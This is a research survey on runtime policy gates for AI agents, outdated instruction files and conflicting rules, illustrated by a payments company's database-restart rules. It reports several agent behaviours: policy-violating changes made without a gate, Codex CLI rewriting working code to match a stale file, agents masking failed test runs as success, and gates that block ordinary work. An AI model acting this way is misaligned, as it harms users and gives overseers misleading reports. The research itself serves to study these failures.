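NOMOS flags a combination when it refuses at least 90% of such calls, a threshold the researchers explain using only this case. None of the airline or retail rules reached it, although one refused five of six calls. The replay would miss a rule that is wrong only in rare circumstances, and it can't assess rules for a tool if the past transcripts contain no successful use of that tool. It also can't show what the agent would have done after a refusal, since a live agent could have asked for the missing confirmation and carried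 on.

### What the gate changed

Yu and colleagues ran a small open-weight model, gemma-4-26B, with and without the gate. They used handwritten reference rules, separate from the rules the gate enforced, to score each call that would change data.

| | Without the gate | With the gate |
|---|---|---|
| Airline: state-changing calls | 353 | 116 |
| Airline: violations | 234 (66.3%) | 3 (2.6%) |
| Retail: state-changing calls | 611 | 582 |
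| Retail: violations | 188 (30.8%) | 40 (6.9%) |

With the gate, which blocked 226 attempts, the airline agent made only a third as many changes. A gate that blocked everything would eliminate violations, so the percentages should be read alongside a measure of useful work. The share of airline tasks completed rose from 39.2% to 47.6%. This increase wasn't statistically significant, but the agent became significantly more likely to succeed at the same task two, three or four times in a row. Most of the changes it no longer made were evidently ones it should not have made. In retail, the number of changes hardly fell and task success stayed about the same, so inactivity can't explain the improvement there.

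The size of the effect also depends on how one reads the clause on customer confirmation. The airline figures are based on reading it to require a separate confirmation for every change. If one "yes" can cover several changes the agent announced together, the violation rate without the gate is 36.8% instead of 66.3%, and the rate with the gate is still 2.6%.

The scores cover only clauses in the reference rules, 16 for the airline and 11 for retail. In an audit, Yu and colleagues found two retail clauses that their original reference set had handled poorly, one on where refunds may go and one on exchanging an item for itself. Adding reference rules for them raised the measured violation rate with the gate from 3.3% to 6.9%, because the compiler had missed both clauses too. A clause missing from both the compiled and reference rules is neither enforced nor counted. The compiler found no candidate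 rules in two of the eight airline sections and four of the 12 retail sections.

### Generated code and a verifier that reads the conversation

ToolGuard, which Zwerdling and colleagues published in 2025, also compiles a policy document, but into ordinary Python code for each tool. As Yu and colleagues describe it, a language model writes the code and revises it until it passes tests based on model-generated examples of compliant and forbidden calls. The tests only check that the code agrees with these examples, so they will miss a mistake if the model misunderstands a clause the same way both times.

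In *POLICYGUARD*, Kang, Yu and Hwang (2026) compared ToolGuard with PolicyGuard, which has a second language model review each state-changing call before it runs. This verifier receives the policy, a checklist for the tool and the conversation so far. It marks each requirement as met or not met, then allows the call or blocks it with a message that explains what to do next. The agent can't skip this check, but the verifier can still misjudge a call.

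The table shows the share of 50 airline tasks that each agent completed in all four of its attempts.

| Agent | No guard | ToolGuard | PolicyGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 46% | 52% | 58% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72% | 58% | 78% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 48% | 44% | 60% |

ToolGuard made two of the three agents less reliable. It blocked 71% to 79% of the state-changing calls they attempted, compared with 37% to 58% for PolicyGuard. Its fixed error messages also didn't specify what was missing, so agents retried without that information. This lengthened conversations more than PolicyGuard's specific advice did.

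Kang and colleagues attribute the difference to the information each guard receives. ToolGuard's code receives the arguments of a call but not the conversation, and by their count, 29 of the 43 airline requirements depend on the conversation or on earlier tool results. For example, the call that books a flight is the same whether or not the customer has agreed to it, so a guard that receives only the call must treat both cases alike and will get one of them wrong.

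They also express this mathematically. Let A be the call, H the history before it, and p(H, A) the probability that the call complies with the policy, given both. Suppose each guard estimates this probability, and its error is the average squared difference between the estimate and the right answer (1 if the call complies and 0 if it doesn't). Then the best guard that sees only A has a larger error than the best guard that sees both, by this amount:

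extra error = E[Var(p(H, A) | A)]

This is how much the probability of compliance varies between histories that lead to the same call. Suppose a rule requires a message to finance before a restart, and half of an agent's restart commands follow one. For a guard that has access to the history, p is always 1 or 0, so the error is zero. A guard that has access only to the command can do no better than estimate 0.5 every time, which gives an error of 0.5² = 0.25. Analysing the command more carefully wouldn't help, because it doesn't contain any information about whether the message was sent.

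In an experiment that supports the argument, the researchers hid the conversation from a version of PolicyGuard without the checklist, and none of 104 attempts at tasks that required a change succeeded. But reading the conversation doesn't explain all of the benefit. When GPT-5.4 reviewed its own calls using the same policy and checklist, reliability rose by 4 percentage points, compared with 12 when a separate verifier did the review.

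PolicyGuard helped much less outside the airline tasks. In retail and telecom, it raised the number of tasks that GPT-5.4 completed in all four attempts by one out of 114 in each domain, or less than one percentage point.

NOMOS lies between the two systems because its gate stores certain facts from the conversation, such as a confirmation, but doesn't interpret the rest. Yu and colleagues built their own version of PolicyGuard and found no significant difference in task success between it and their gate on the airline tasks. The verifier required 347 additional model calls over 250 conversations, and the conversations took 74% longer on average. For a company with modest traffic, the extra calls and time may be reasonable for enforcing rules that depend on what people said.

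### Rules in a formal policy language

Cedar is an open-source language from Amazon Web Services for rules about who may do what. Because it is much more limited than Python, programs can analyse a set of Cedar rules for certain logical errors before anyone uses them. In *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (Mondl, Maisel and Brock, 2026), a language model translated an agent's instructions, tool descriptions and policy into Cedar. A program then checked the result for syntax errors, contradictions and rules with no effect. Another model judged whether the rules matched the original text, and the first model revised them using feedback from both checks.

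Mondl and colleagues used a policy of 88 rules for agents that work with medical records. Earlier researchers had written checks by hand for 23 of these rules. Mondl and colleagues report that their pipeline covered substantially more, but they don't give a comparable count.

Mondl and colleagues tested the Cedar rules by replaying recorded runs. On ordinary tasks, the rules blocked 94% to 100% of the runs in which an agent tried to change a record. They interpret these rates as evidence of wider coverage. But a rule that forbade every change would have blocked 100% of these runs, and they didn't measure how much legitimate work agents could still do.

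Two of the rules that fired most often require the agent to restate who the patient is and to obtain confirmation before changing a record. A live agent might have met both requirements after being refused once, in which case the rules would have done little harm. But if the agent had nobody to ask for confirmation, the rules would have stopped nearly all of its work. The replay can't distinguish these outcomes. The researchers warn that developers may switch off protection that is too strict.

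Cedar also evaluates each request without remembering earlier ones. A rule like "collect evidence before restoring the computer" therefore needs another program to keep the history and supply it with each request. Even after the logical analysis, a policy's meaning still needs to be checked against its source, since a policy can be free of contradictions and still mean the opposite of what was intended there.

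### Norms that resist a check

A check can only test facts that some system records. The airline policy tells agents to list the details of a change and then get a "yes". A program can look for the "yes", but Yu and colleagues left the list out of their reference checker because software can't reliably judge whether the list was adequate.

When a program can't check the fact a rule depends on, it has to check a substitute. In another set of tests, NOMOS enforced a rule that agents must not make changes the user hasn't asked for. For most tools, the gate looked for verbs such as "update" or "pay" in the user's messages. A matching verb can show that the user wanted some change, but not that they wanted the one the agent is about to make. The gate also refused a legitimate request to "add an event" because "add" wasn't among the verbs.

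A check that stands in for the real rule can block most ordinary tasks. Another NOMOS policy, for an office chat system, relied mainly on whether the user had named the person, channel or web address that the agent tried to use. But ordinary tasks often required the agent to find these by reading messages, as when a user asked for a summary of an article a colleague had posted. With the policy enforced, success on ordinary tasks fell from 90.5% to 14.3%.

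The norm about found credentials has the same problem. A gate could require that the user has named the credential, but agents legitimately use many credentials that their configuration supplies and no user mentions. Tokens with narrow permissions are therefore still the better check.

"Use your judgement" is even harder to turn into a check, because it doesn't specify a fact to test. A company can replace it with a threshold, such as a maximum refund, and accept that some cases near the limit will be decided wrongly. It can also let a verifier like PolicyGuard decide, which moves the judgement to another model. Or it can require a person's approval, which a program can easily check for, but someone must then decide which actions need approval.

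Gates also can't make an agent act, because they run only when the agent makes a call. "Tell finance before a restart" is enforceable only because the gate can block the restart until the agent has sent the message. "If queries hang for more than five minutes, restart the primary" has no later action to block, so the company would need to alert someone if the agent hasn't responded. A gate on tool calls also doesn't cover what the agent says, such as promising a customer a refund without issuing one.

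For the payments company, these limits divide the restart rules as follows.

| Rule | Possible check | What the check can't settle |
|---|---|---|
| Do not restart while the replica is behind | Block until the replica reports that it has caught up | What to do if the replica never catches up |
| Tell finance before a restart | Block until the messaging system has a record of the message | Whether anyone in finance has read it |
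| Do not restart during month-end close | Block until finance's calendar shows no close | Whether an outage is bad enough to justify an exception |
| Restart if queries hang for more than five minutes | None at the gate; an alarm if nobody acts | Whether a restart would fix the cause |
| Use judgement in an emergency | Block until the engineer on duty approves | Whether the approval is wise |

The company still has to give the agent the first three rules as instructions. Otherwise, the agent will learn about each one only when the gate blocks a restart, while customers are already waiting to pay.

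## Rules that have gone out of date

A rule can be correct when someone writes it and wrong a year later. The payments company's restart rules come from a 2023 runbook and a 2024 postmortem, but according to the 2025 decision record, payments has moved to a new cluster where a restart loses no writes. Suppose the company had already built a check on whether the replica has caught up, and the new cluster doesn't report that status. The check would now block every restart if it were written as a precondition. If it were written as a prohibition, it would never block one, and no error message would reveal this.

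### How a rule expires

The most visible cause of outdated rules is a change in the system they refer to. *When Instruction Files Go Stale* (Mehtiyev, Tadesse and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of pyflow, a tool for analysing Python programs. Its instruction file lists a command for running one group of tests. In July 2026 the developers moved those tests to another folder, and they later edited the file twice without correcting the command.

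The reason for a rule can also lapse while the system stays the same. A ban on Friday releases makes sense while nobody works at weekends, but loses its purpose once the company hires a weekend shift. If a reorganization dissolves the database team, an agent that needs that team's approval has nobody to ask. People may also stop following a rule, for good or bad reasons, without deleting it.

More capable models won't solve this by themselves. *Superintelligent Software Engineering* (2026) argues that they can infer more decisions from a project's code, but can't detect when someone has since reversed one of those decisions.

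### How common outdated instructions are

Treude and Baltes (2026), in *Context Rot in AI-Assisted Software Development*, ran an existing documentation checker on the instruction files of 356 public repositories. The checker looks for names of functions, files and other items that were in the code when developers first committed the instruction file but are no longer there. It flagged at least one such name in 82 repositories (23.0%).

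The 23.0% is the share of repositories with at least one flagged reference. The checker flagged 230 of 18,048 references (1.27%), but the average repository had about 51 references, so even a low rate affects many repositories. One of the researchers inspected 50 flagged references and judged 32 to be outdated. The method also misses references that developers added in later edits. Treude and Baltes regard the 23.0% as a sign that such checks are feasible, not as a precise rate.

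In *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?*, Ghimire and Damian (2026) checked 41,090 mentions of files and folders in the instruction files of 3,346 projects. They estimate that 2.2% were wrong, similar to the 3.5% for the same projects' README files, which are written for people. Just over half of the errors had been there from the start.

Ghimire and Damian also followed 44,732 mentions that were correct when written. Each month, 0.99 of every 100 mentions went out of date. At that rate, a project with nine mentions, the median, would lose about one a year. Half of the mentions that expired did so within 20 days, which Ghimire and Damian interpret as a sign that files go stale early, while developers are still reorganizing the code. But they followed the typical mention for only 1.7 months, so they had little chance to observe slower decay. Developers fixed 61% of the outdated mentions,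 mostly in the same commit that moved the code. The rest were still wrong when the study ended, and had been for a median of 59 days.

Other studies count how often people edit the files:

- Denisov-Blanch, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *A Few Pages of Markdown*, report that companies committed 73.8% of their AI configuration files once and never modified them. The study covered 441 company repositories but found such files in only 217.
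- *A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents* (2026) found exactly one commit for 58.45% of 6,145 files. However, 66.5% of the files were less than six months old.
- Shanto, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Toward an Evidence-Based Template for Agent Instruction Files*, found only one recorded modification for 40.4% of the files whose history they analysed.

These figures measure how files are maintained, not whether they are out of date, since a file nobody has edited may still be correct. The first two studies covered only things a program can find in a repository, so they give no rate for rules like "tell finance before a restart".

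### What agents do with an outdated convention

Mohammadi, Klein and colleagues (2026), in *The Working Set of a Coding Agent*, gave agents a written standard that contradicted the project's working code. In all 39 trials, the agents followed the standard on every contested decision. The researchers then measured how often agents chose the better of two ways to write the code. Agents chose it 100% of the time with a correct standard, 33% of the time with no standard and only code that demonstrated the better way, and 0% of the time with a standard that demanded the worse way. An outdated standard was worse than none because it stopped agents from learning from the code.

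In *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (October 2026), Xu and Wu tested whether agents notice such conflicts and whether users can change the outcome. They built 40 small Python projects, each with working code, passing tests, an instruction file and a request for a new feature. Adding the feature involved four or five choices between two conventions. For example, the file might tell agents to report progress with the print function while every existing module used the logging system. Each of the 16 kinds of conflict appeared in both directions across the projects, so that a model's preference for one convention wouldn't favour either the file or the code.

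The agents were Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent, with GPT-6 Sol. Each agent attempted every project twice unchanged and twice with a sentence added to the user's personal instruction file, for a total of 320 runs. The added instruction was to follow the existing code wherever it conflicted with the documentation, and to list the conflicts in the final reply.

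Without the sentence, 90.1% of the choices followed the outdated file and 4.2% followed the code. With it, 91.4% followed the code.

| | Claude Code, without the sentence | Claude Code, with it | Codex CLI, without the sentence | Codex CLI, with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choices that followed the code | 7.5% | 94.4% | 0.8% | 88.3% |
| Runs that reported a conflict | 79 of 80 | 80 of 80 | 2 of 80 | 80 of 80 |
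| Runs that rewrote existing code | 0 of 80 | 0 of 80 | 20 of 80 | 0 of 80 |
| Runs that passed all tests | 100% | 100% | 78.8% | 100% |

Claude Code usually noticed the conflict but followed the file anyway. One of its replies treated the existing code as the error, listing four modules that "go against CLAUDE.md". Codex CLI seldom mentioned the conflict. In a quarter of its runs without the sentence, it rewrote working code to match the file. Those rewrites removed a median of 198 lines, and the project's original tests failed in 17 of the 20 runs.

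Calling all of this a mistake would be harsh, because a conflict between a file and the code doesn't by itself show whether the team has abandoned print or has just decided to adopt it. Xu and Wu built every project on the assumption that the file was outdated, so their experiment couldn't measure what harm the sentence does when the file is right.

### Why the file wins

Xu and Wu's explanation starts with how the rules are worded. A line like "Use print() for progress messages" describes how the code looked when someone wrote the line, but is phrased as a command. When the code changes, the line no longer describes it accurately but still reads as a command.

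The instruction file and the code reach the model in different ways. Claude Code puts the instruction file in a user message, preceded by a statement that the model must follow it exactly. Codex CLI also uses a user message, but without that statement. The model sees the code later, as tool output, when it uses a tool to read a file.

Finally, developers train models to rank instructions from the system or user above text that tools return. This protects against prompt injection, in which a web page or file contains hidden instructions for the agent. The same training gives an outdated instruction priority over the code it once described. On this account, the extra sentence works because it is also an instruction and addresses this specific conflict.

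The results are consistent with this explanation but don't rule out others. Xu and Wu didn't swap the channels, for instance by putting the code in the user's message and the convention in a tool's output. Models may also prefer an explicit sentence to a pattern they have to infer, wherever each appears. Mohammadi and colleagues observed the same preference but left open whether it came from authority, the form of the source or reading order. *ContextCov* (2026) describes the opposite behavior, in which agents copied common patterns in nearby code and neglected the documented rule, although its evidence comes from informal probing.

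### Commands, procedures and locations

Coding conventions are an awkward case because an agent can follow either the file or the code. An agent that uses an outdated path, however, should hit an error. In November 2026, Mehtiyev and colleagues studied three real outdated lines, each from a different project. They had Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 fix 22 bugs with the line left as it was, corrected or removed, for a total of 732 runs. The table shows how many runs used the outdated path.

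| Kind of line | Left outdated | Corrected | Removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command for running tests | 78 of 80 | 0 of 80 | 1 of 80 |
| Procedure for adding a component | 55 of 80 | 0 of 80 | 20 of 80 |
| Location of some code | 0 of 84 | 0 of 84 | 0 of 84 |

Much of the difference came from the tasks. Every fix to pyflow ended with running the tests, so the agents needed the command. The procedure mattered most when the bug report was vague. Agents went to the outdated folder in 39 of 40 runs with a vague report, compared with 16 of 40 when the report named the faulty function. None of the tasks in the third project needed the file whose location was wrong, so the zero doesn't show that outdated locations are harmless in general.

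The agents fixed the bug in nearly every run, so anyone who checked only the result would miss the problem. The outdated test command found no tests and exited with an error, but the agents had shortened its output in a way that made the shell report success. As a result, the first check of the repair tested nothing in 19 of Sonnet's 40 runs. Sonnet made about two more tool calls per run with the outdated command, but this difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

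Correcting the outdated line worked better than deleting it. Without the procedure, some agents guessed the old folder from the structure of the code. Without the test command, Sonnet used as many calls as it did with the outdated command, because it had to work out how to run the tests.

Agents used an outdated path in 133 runs. They found the current path in 130 of those runs but mentioned the mismatch in the final reply in only 21. None corrected the instruction file or suggested doing so, which left the same problem for the next session. The agents had been asked only to fix a bug, and they might well have corrected the file if told to.

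The duty to tell finance could fail silently in a similar way. If finance moves to a new chat channel and the old one stays open, the agent's message will go through and a gate will find a record of it, but nobody in finance will read the message.

### When the code should win

The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe compared a man shopping from a list with a detective who follows him and writes down what he buys. If the basket doesn't match the shopper's list, the mistake is in the shopping, but if it doesn't match the detective's list, the mistake is in the list. Instruction files mix instructions, like the shopper's list, with descriptions, like the detective's, often in the same imperative wording.

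Xu and Wu draw much the same distinction between descriptions and rules. An agent can check a description such as "We use print for progress messages" against the code, while a rule such as "Run the tests before you commit" still applies even if people neglect it. Their extra sentence suits descriptions. When a description is out of date, the code is the better guide, and the team can use the agent's list of conflicts to find the lines to correct.

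But the sentence also covers descriptions that are still current. In one of Mohammadi and colleagues' setups, the written standard required programmers to store money as whole cents, which avoids rounding errors, while the existing code used fractions. An agent that followed the code over the standard would presumably copy the mistake.

Ghimire and Damian found many real rules that this remedy could undo. They examined 184 rules about which parts of a program may use which other parts or outside libraries. Human review confirmed that the code already broke 33 of them (18%) on the day they were written. In 26 of these cases, all the offending code was older than the project's first instruction file. The rules hadn't gone out of date, and at least some described a change that the team was still making. One project told agents not to use MUI, a library of interface components, because the team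 was removing it. The code imported MUI in 132 places when the rule was written and still did in 74 at the end of the study, so an agent that follows existing code would take using MUI to be a convention.

Ghimire and Damian suggest that such a rule should state the target, the current exceptions and the direction of change. For example, "New code must not use MUI; the remaining uses are awaiting removal" gives an agent much less reason to treat old code as permission to use MUI.

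### When practice has drifted

Existing practice can also be wrong because people have gradually stopped following a rule that still matters. Diane Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance, and her account of the space shuttle *Challenger* shows how slowly it can happen. After the second shuttle flight, in 1981, engineers found that hot gas had eroded a rocket seal that was not supposed to be damaged at all. They concluded that a safety margin remained, and accepted the damage then and on later flights. In 1985 NASA made the problem a formal constraint on launches, then waived the constraint for one flight after another until *Challenger* broke apart in January 1986.

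Vaughan argued that engineers and managers mostly believed they were following proper procedure rather than knowingly breaking rules, because each decision departed only slightly from the one before. An extractor that reads such an organization's records will find a consistent, well-documented practice and may treat the original limit as expired.

A run of good outcomes is weak evidence that a rule is unnecessary. Suppose operators at the payments company stop telling finance about restarts, and one unannounced restart in 20 spoils finance's work. The chance that ten in a row do no harm is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, so a program that retires rules after ten harmless restarts would probably retire this one even though the company needs it.

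The danger a rule guards against is a better guide to whether the rule is out of date than how often people follow it. If the danger is gone, or something else now guards against it, the rule has expired. If the danger remains but hasn't caused harm yet, people have drifted away from a rule that still applies. A log is seldom enough to tell these cases apart, so someone who understands the danger has to decide.

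Agents could speed up such drift. An agent that takes existing work as its standard may copy a violation, which leaves two for the next agent to find. The rules that Ghimire and Damian studied show little sign of this so far, with only 14 of 7,480 later commits adding a confirmed violation. Commits with visible traces of an AI agent added confirmed violations at 1.8 times the rate of others, but with so few violations the difference could easily be due to chance.

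### The payments company after the move

The 2025 decision record ended the danger of losing payments in a restart. It doesn't follow that every rule about restarts has lapsed.

| Rule | What the move changes | Sensible response |
|---|---|---|
| Do not restart while the replica is behind | A restart no longer loses payments | Retire the rule for the new cluster; keep it for any data still on the old servers |
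| Do not restart during month-end close | One possible reason has gone, but finance may still need to work undisturbed | Ask finance |
| Tell finance before a restart | Nothing in the record affects finance's need to know | Keep the rule |
| Restart the primary if queries hang for more than five minutes | The servers are different | Ask an engineer whether a restart is still the right repair |

The data-loss rule and the duty to tell finance are both based on the 2024 postmortem. If the company's rule store links each rule only to its source document, a program may mark the whole postmortem as outdated and retire both rules. The link should therefore also identify the reason for each rule. The data-loss rule is out of date because a restart can no longer lose payments, but finance still needs to know when the database is unavailable.

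The status field of a decision record doesn't solve this. Teams mark an old record as superseded and keep it, but *Record Sufficiency* (2026) observes that the format has no place for the scope of a status or for what the status leaves unsettled. Even if someone marked an earlier decision about the old servers as superseded, a reader couldn't tell from the label which habits the company still expects of its operators.

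The ticket log can help if it covers restarts after the move. If operators kept telling finance about them, they evidently still saw a reason to. If the messages stopped on the day of the move, the company should ask why. Operators may have agreed with finance that the messages were no longer useful, or assumed that a restart without data loss didn't affect anyone else.

### Noticing that a rule has expired

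The safeguard that takes the least work is a program that checks whether the files, commands and other items in a rule still exist. Treude and Baltes say teams can run their check automatically on every change to the code. Mehtiyev and colleagues propose a similar warning when an agent loads its instruction file, and suggest that agents treat "no tests ran" as a failure, but they haven't tested either idea. Such checks work for paths and commands, but they can't tell whether the Friday ban is out of date, because it contains no such item to check.

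*Codified Context* (Vasilopoulos, 2026) describes a drift detector for a project with 108,000 lines of code and 34 specification documents written for agents. A table links each part of the system to its files. At the start of a session, the detector checks recent commits and, if someone has changed a part of the code without updating its specification, adds a warning to the agent's context. The warning means that the specification might be wrong, since many code changes don't affect it.

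Outdated specifications were the main cause of failure in Vasilopoulos's system. In one case, a document still described old data fields, and an agent connected a game's damage calculations to code the project had abandoned. Upkeep took one to two hours a week, including a review of all the documents every two weeks. This was one developer's project, and Vasilopoulos doesn't report how many outdated documents the detector caught or how often it raised a false alarm.

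Some rules need a person to review them because the changes that make them outdated, such as a reorganization of the finance team, don't show up in the code. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, recommends giving each instruction an owner, a reason, the failure it addresses and a condition for deleting it. The owner has to be specific enough that somebody carries out the review. "Engineering" is too broad, and a named employee may leave, so a role such as "the engineer in charge of payments operations" is usually safer.

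The owner also needs to know when to review the rule. Shanto and colleagues suggest doing so after an agent's error, after a change to the repository, and periodically, though they found no established best interval for periodic checks. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, has a more detailed scheme for test evidence that would also suit rules. Each record lists what it depends on, its owner, a review date, an optional expiry date, and the events that call it into question. The response to a change depends on its size and on how much the record relies on the part that changed. A minor change may only need an entry in the record, while a larger one may require a new test or a person to confirm the evidence.

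| Safeguard | What it can notice | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Check that named items exist | Moved files, deleted commands | A lapsed reason, or an old item that still exists but no longer matters |
| Warning after a related change | Changes to the system that may affect a rule | Changes in teams, laws or working habits |
| Named owner | A lapsed reason, if the owner hears of it | Anything that happens after the owner's role disappears |
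| Review date | Slow changes that trigger no warning | Changes between reviews |
| Deletion condition | The event that the author foresaw | Events that nobody foresaw |

It is reasonable for a permission to expire automatically. If the company lets an agent restart the primary without approval during a two-week migration, that permission should end with the migration. If it ends too early, at worst the agent has to ask. But when a prohibition expires automatically, the agent can do something that may still be dangerous. A prohibition that passes its review date should therefore stay in force until someone decides to retire it, and its owner should get a reminder.

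For the duty to tell finance, a complete entry might read:

- **Rule:** Tell finance before restarting the payments database.
- **Reason:** Finance needs to know when the database will be unavailable.
- **Owner:** The engineer in charge of payments operations.
- **Review:** After any change to the payments cluster, finance's reporting system or finance's chat channel, and at least once a year.
- **Delete when:** Finance confirms that restarts no longer affect its work.

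With this entry, the 2025 move would have triggered a review, and the owner would have found that the reason still held. The deletion condition also keeps the duty in place after a run of quiet, unannounced restarts, because only finance can confirm that it no longer needs the message.

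## Sources that contradict each other

Rules can contradict each other even when all are up to date. Suppose the payments company reviews its restart rules after the move to the new cluster. An engineer confirms that a restart is still the right repair when queries hang for more than five minutes, and finance confirms that it still needs to work undisturbed during month-end close. One night during close, queries hang for six minutes. The runbook requires a restart and the rule inferred from the postmortem forbids one, so the agent will break a rule whatever it does.

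### Kinds of conflict

*CLASH* (Sami, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for finding contradictions in policy documents. It defines two rules as contradictory if there is a situation where both apply and no single course of action satisfies both.

Taken literally, this definition leaves out conflicts between a permission and a prohibition, because an agent can satisfy both rules by never using the permission. The researchers still include these conflicts among their seven types. *Modeling Normative Multi-Agent Systems from a Kelsenian Perspective* (2017) describes Hamner Hill's solution, which separates contradictions, where nobody can comply with both norms, from collisions, where using a permission breaks another norm. Collisions matter because an agent that finds only the permission may break the prohibition without knowing it.

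| Kind of conflict | Invented example | Result |
|---|---|---|
| One rule requires what another forbids | Restart if queries hang; do not restart during close | Any choice breaks a rule |
| One rule permits what another forbids | The engineer on duty may restart the primary; nobody may restart it without a manager's approval | Using the permission can break the prohibition |
| Two thresholds differ | One guide requires a restart after five minutes, another forbids one before ten | The guides disagree between five and ten minutes |
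| Two duties compete for time | Restart within five minutes; first give finance 15 minutes to reply | Each duty is possible alone, but not both together |

Two rules with different thresholds don't always conflict. *Classifying Norm Conflicts using Learned Semantic Representations* (Aires, Granada and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a contract in which one clause requires a prototype by 1 May and another requires the same prototype by 12 June. The paper counts this as a conflict, but a supplier who delivers by 1 May satisfies both clauses.

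Other conflicts are hard to notice because the rules mention different actions. In another of their examples, one rule requires or allows ships to help people in danger in a certain area, and another forbids ships to enter it. In a second pair, one rule requires a state to replace the rails on a line, and the other forbids it to hamper transport on that line. At the payments company, "restart the primary" conflicts with "do not disconnect finance's reports", but only someone who knows that a restart disconnects everybody would notice.

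### Conflicts that disappear once the scope is clear

Many apparent conflicts involve rules that never apply to the same case. Sami and colleagues point out that a university can have one leave policy for faculty and a stricter one for temporary staff without contradiction. Likewise, a runbook for the payments company's old servers doesn't conflict with a different procedure for the new cluster.

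Exceptions cause similar false alarms. If a policy states a general rule in one sentence and the exception in the next, a program that reads only the general rule may report a conflict with another document that mentions the exception. Instructions that cover different periods can also appear to conflict. *A Defeasible Deontic Calculus for Resolving Norm Conflicts* (2024) gives the example of "You must cook on Monday" and "Helping cook in the morning is optional", which are compatible because the person can cook later in the day.

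An extraction method that loses the conditions attached to rules will create conflicts that the sources don't contain. When two extracted rules disagree, the first step is to reread both source passages.

### Finding conflicts

The simplest method compares every rule with every other. For n rules, this takes n(n − 1)/2 comparisons, so a company with 40 rules needs 780. One of the collections that Sami and colleagues used, 100 personnel policies from a local government body, has 1,755 clauses:

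1,755 × 1,754 / 2 = 1,539,135 pairs

Comparing every pair of rules would still miss some conflicts. Suppose the payments company has three rules: restart if queries hang, tell finance before a restart, and never message finance at night. An operator can follow any two of them, but not all three when queries hang at night. Checking every group of three among 40 rules takes 9,880 comparisons.

*Detecting Logical Relation In Contract Clauses* (2021) describes an early system by João Paulo Aires and colleagues that found the sentences in a contract that stated norms, extracted the party, type of norm and action from each, and then looked for conflicts. In the 2019 study, Aires and colleagues skipped this extraction. They converted each sentence into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and trained a classifier on pairs of these lists to decide whether two norms conflicted and, if so,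 which of four types of conflict they formed. It was right 70% of the time, or 77% when every pair was known to conflict.

Those figures are a poor guide to performance on an ordinary contract. The data contained only 228 conflicts, and volunteers had created many of them by editing copies of real clauses. Half of the test pairs conflicted, whereas almost none do in a real contract, where even a modest false-alarm rate would produce more false alarms than there are real conflicts.

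*An automatic tool for checking multi-party contracts* (2018) describes a program that takes a contract written in a formal language, maps the states the contract can reach, and searches each state for conflicting norms. The program also considers who acts, since two actions that one person can't combine may be compatible if two people perform them. It depends on someone having recorded which actions exclude each other. If nobody has recorded that a restart disconnects finance's reports, the program won't find that conflict.

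**Language models.** Sami and colleagues' system first narrows down the pairs and then examines the remaining ones closely:

1. A model adds a sentence to each clause explaining what it does and to whom it applies.
2. The program finds the clauses closest in meaning to each one. To improve the ranking, a model also writes an imaginary clause that would contradict the original, and the program favours real clauses that resemble it.
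3. A small model discards pairs that clearly don't conflict.
4. A larger model judges each remaining pair with the five clauses before and after each clause in view.

The local government policies contained 100 planted contradictions. The second step left about 31,000 pairs, and the third left 490. GPT-5.1 confirmed 76 of the planted contradictions, with five false alarms, for an F1 of 84.0%. Without the surrounding clauses, it confirmed 81 but raised 29 false alarms. On a university's regulations the F1 was 86.9%, and the best model reached 92.1% on a set of confidentiality agreements.

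The results were worse for contradictions between documents, the kind the payments company has. On the local government policies, the models found 82% to 94% of the contradictions within a document but only 55% to 59% of those between documents. The precision figures may also be too high, because the researchers did not count false alarms that involved a clause from one of the planted pairs.

The system also found five contradictions that nobody had planted, three in the university's regulations and two in US Defense Department personnel policies. For example, one defense policy puts people on a re-employment list ahead of military spouses, while another requires managers to select a spouse who is among the best qualified candidates. At least one of the five is debatable. The university requires employees to be "in pay status" to receive any raise, but promises people returning from unpaid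 leave the raises they missed. Someone who has returned is in pay status again, so the two rules seem compatible.

Simpler methods raise more false alarms. When Sami and colleagues gave models whole documents and asked for contradictions, less than 14% of the answers were correct. In *A Systematic Evaluation of Traditional Privacy Policy Analysis Tools Against LLMs* (2026), the best language-model setup had a precision of 26.3%, while the specialised tools found no valid contradictions. *Configuration Smells in AGENTS.md Files* (2026) reports 28 suspected conflicts in instruction files, and a researcher confirmed 16 of them. In one file, two neighbouring sections gave agents different folders for new components.

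### Three legal maxims

Lawyers have long used three maxims to decide which of two conflicting rules prevails:

- **Higher authority** (*lex superior*): a constitution prevails over an ordinary law.
- **Later date** (*lex posterior*): a newer law prevails over an older one.
- **Greater specificity** (*lex specialis*): a rule for a particular case prevails over a general rule.

Settling a conflict by who imposed each rule, or when, requires information that an extracted rule may lack. *Policy-Adaptable Methods For Resolving Normative Conflicts Through Argumentation and Graph Colouring* (2025) discusses a set of table manners in which a general norm gives way when the food is asparagus. Nobody knows who imposed these norms or when, so the conflict can only be settled by favoring the more specific norm. A norm mined from a ticket log has much the same problem, because a habit has no author or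 date of adoption. Provenance therefore helps resolve conflicts as well as check individual rules.

The maxims can also conflict. In an example from *Revision of Defeasible Logic Preferences* (2012), an army relies on the higher authority of one norm, while the other side argues that another law is more specific because it explicitly covers foreigners who join the army to obtain citizenship. *Well-Founded Semantics for Extended Logic Programs with Dynamic Preferences* describes a similar dispute over a creditor's claim to a ship. The newer law favours the creditor but the law with higher authority doesn't, so the maxims don't settle the dispute until someone decides which takes priority.

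### A derivation in defeasible deontic logic

Defeasible logic resembles the default rules for exceptions, but it explicitly records which rule prevails over which. The philosopher Donald Nute introduced it, and Guido Governatori and colleagues extended it to obligations and permissions. In *Computing Strong and Weak Permissions in Defeasible Logic* (2012), a theory consists of facts, rules and a superiority relation, which lists pairs of rules in which one is stronger than the other.

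The conflict at the payments company needs two facts and two rules. O means "it is obligatory that", ¬ means "not", and ⇒ means "normally leads to":

facts: hanging, close

r1 (runbook): hanging ⇒ O restart

r2 (postmortem): hanging, close ⇒ O ¬restart

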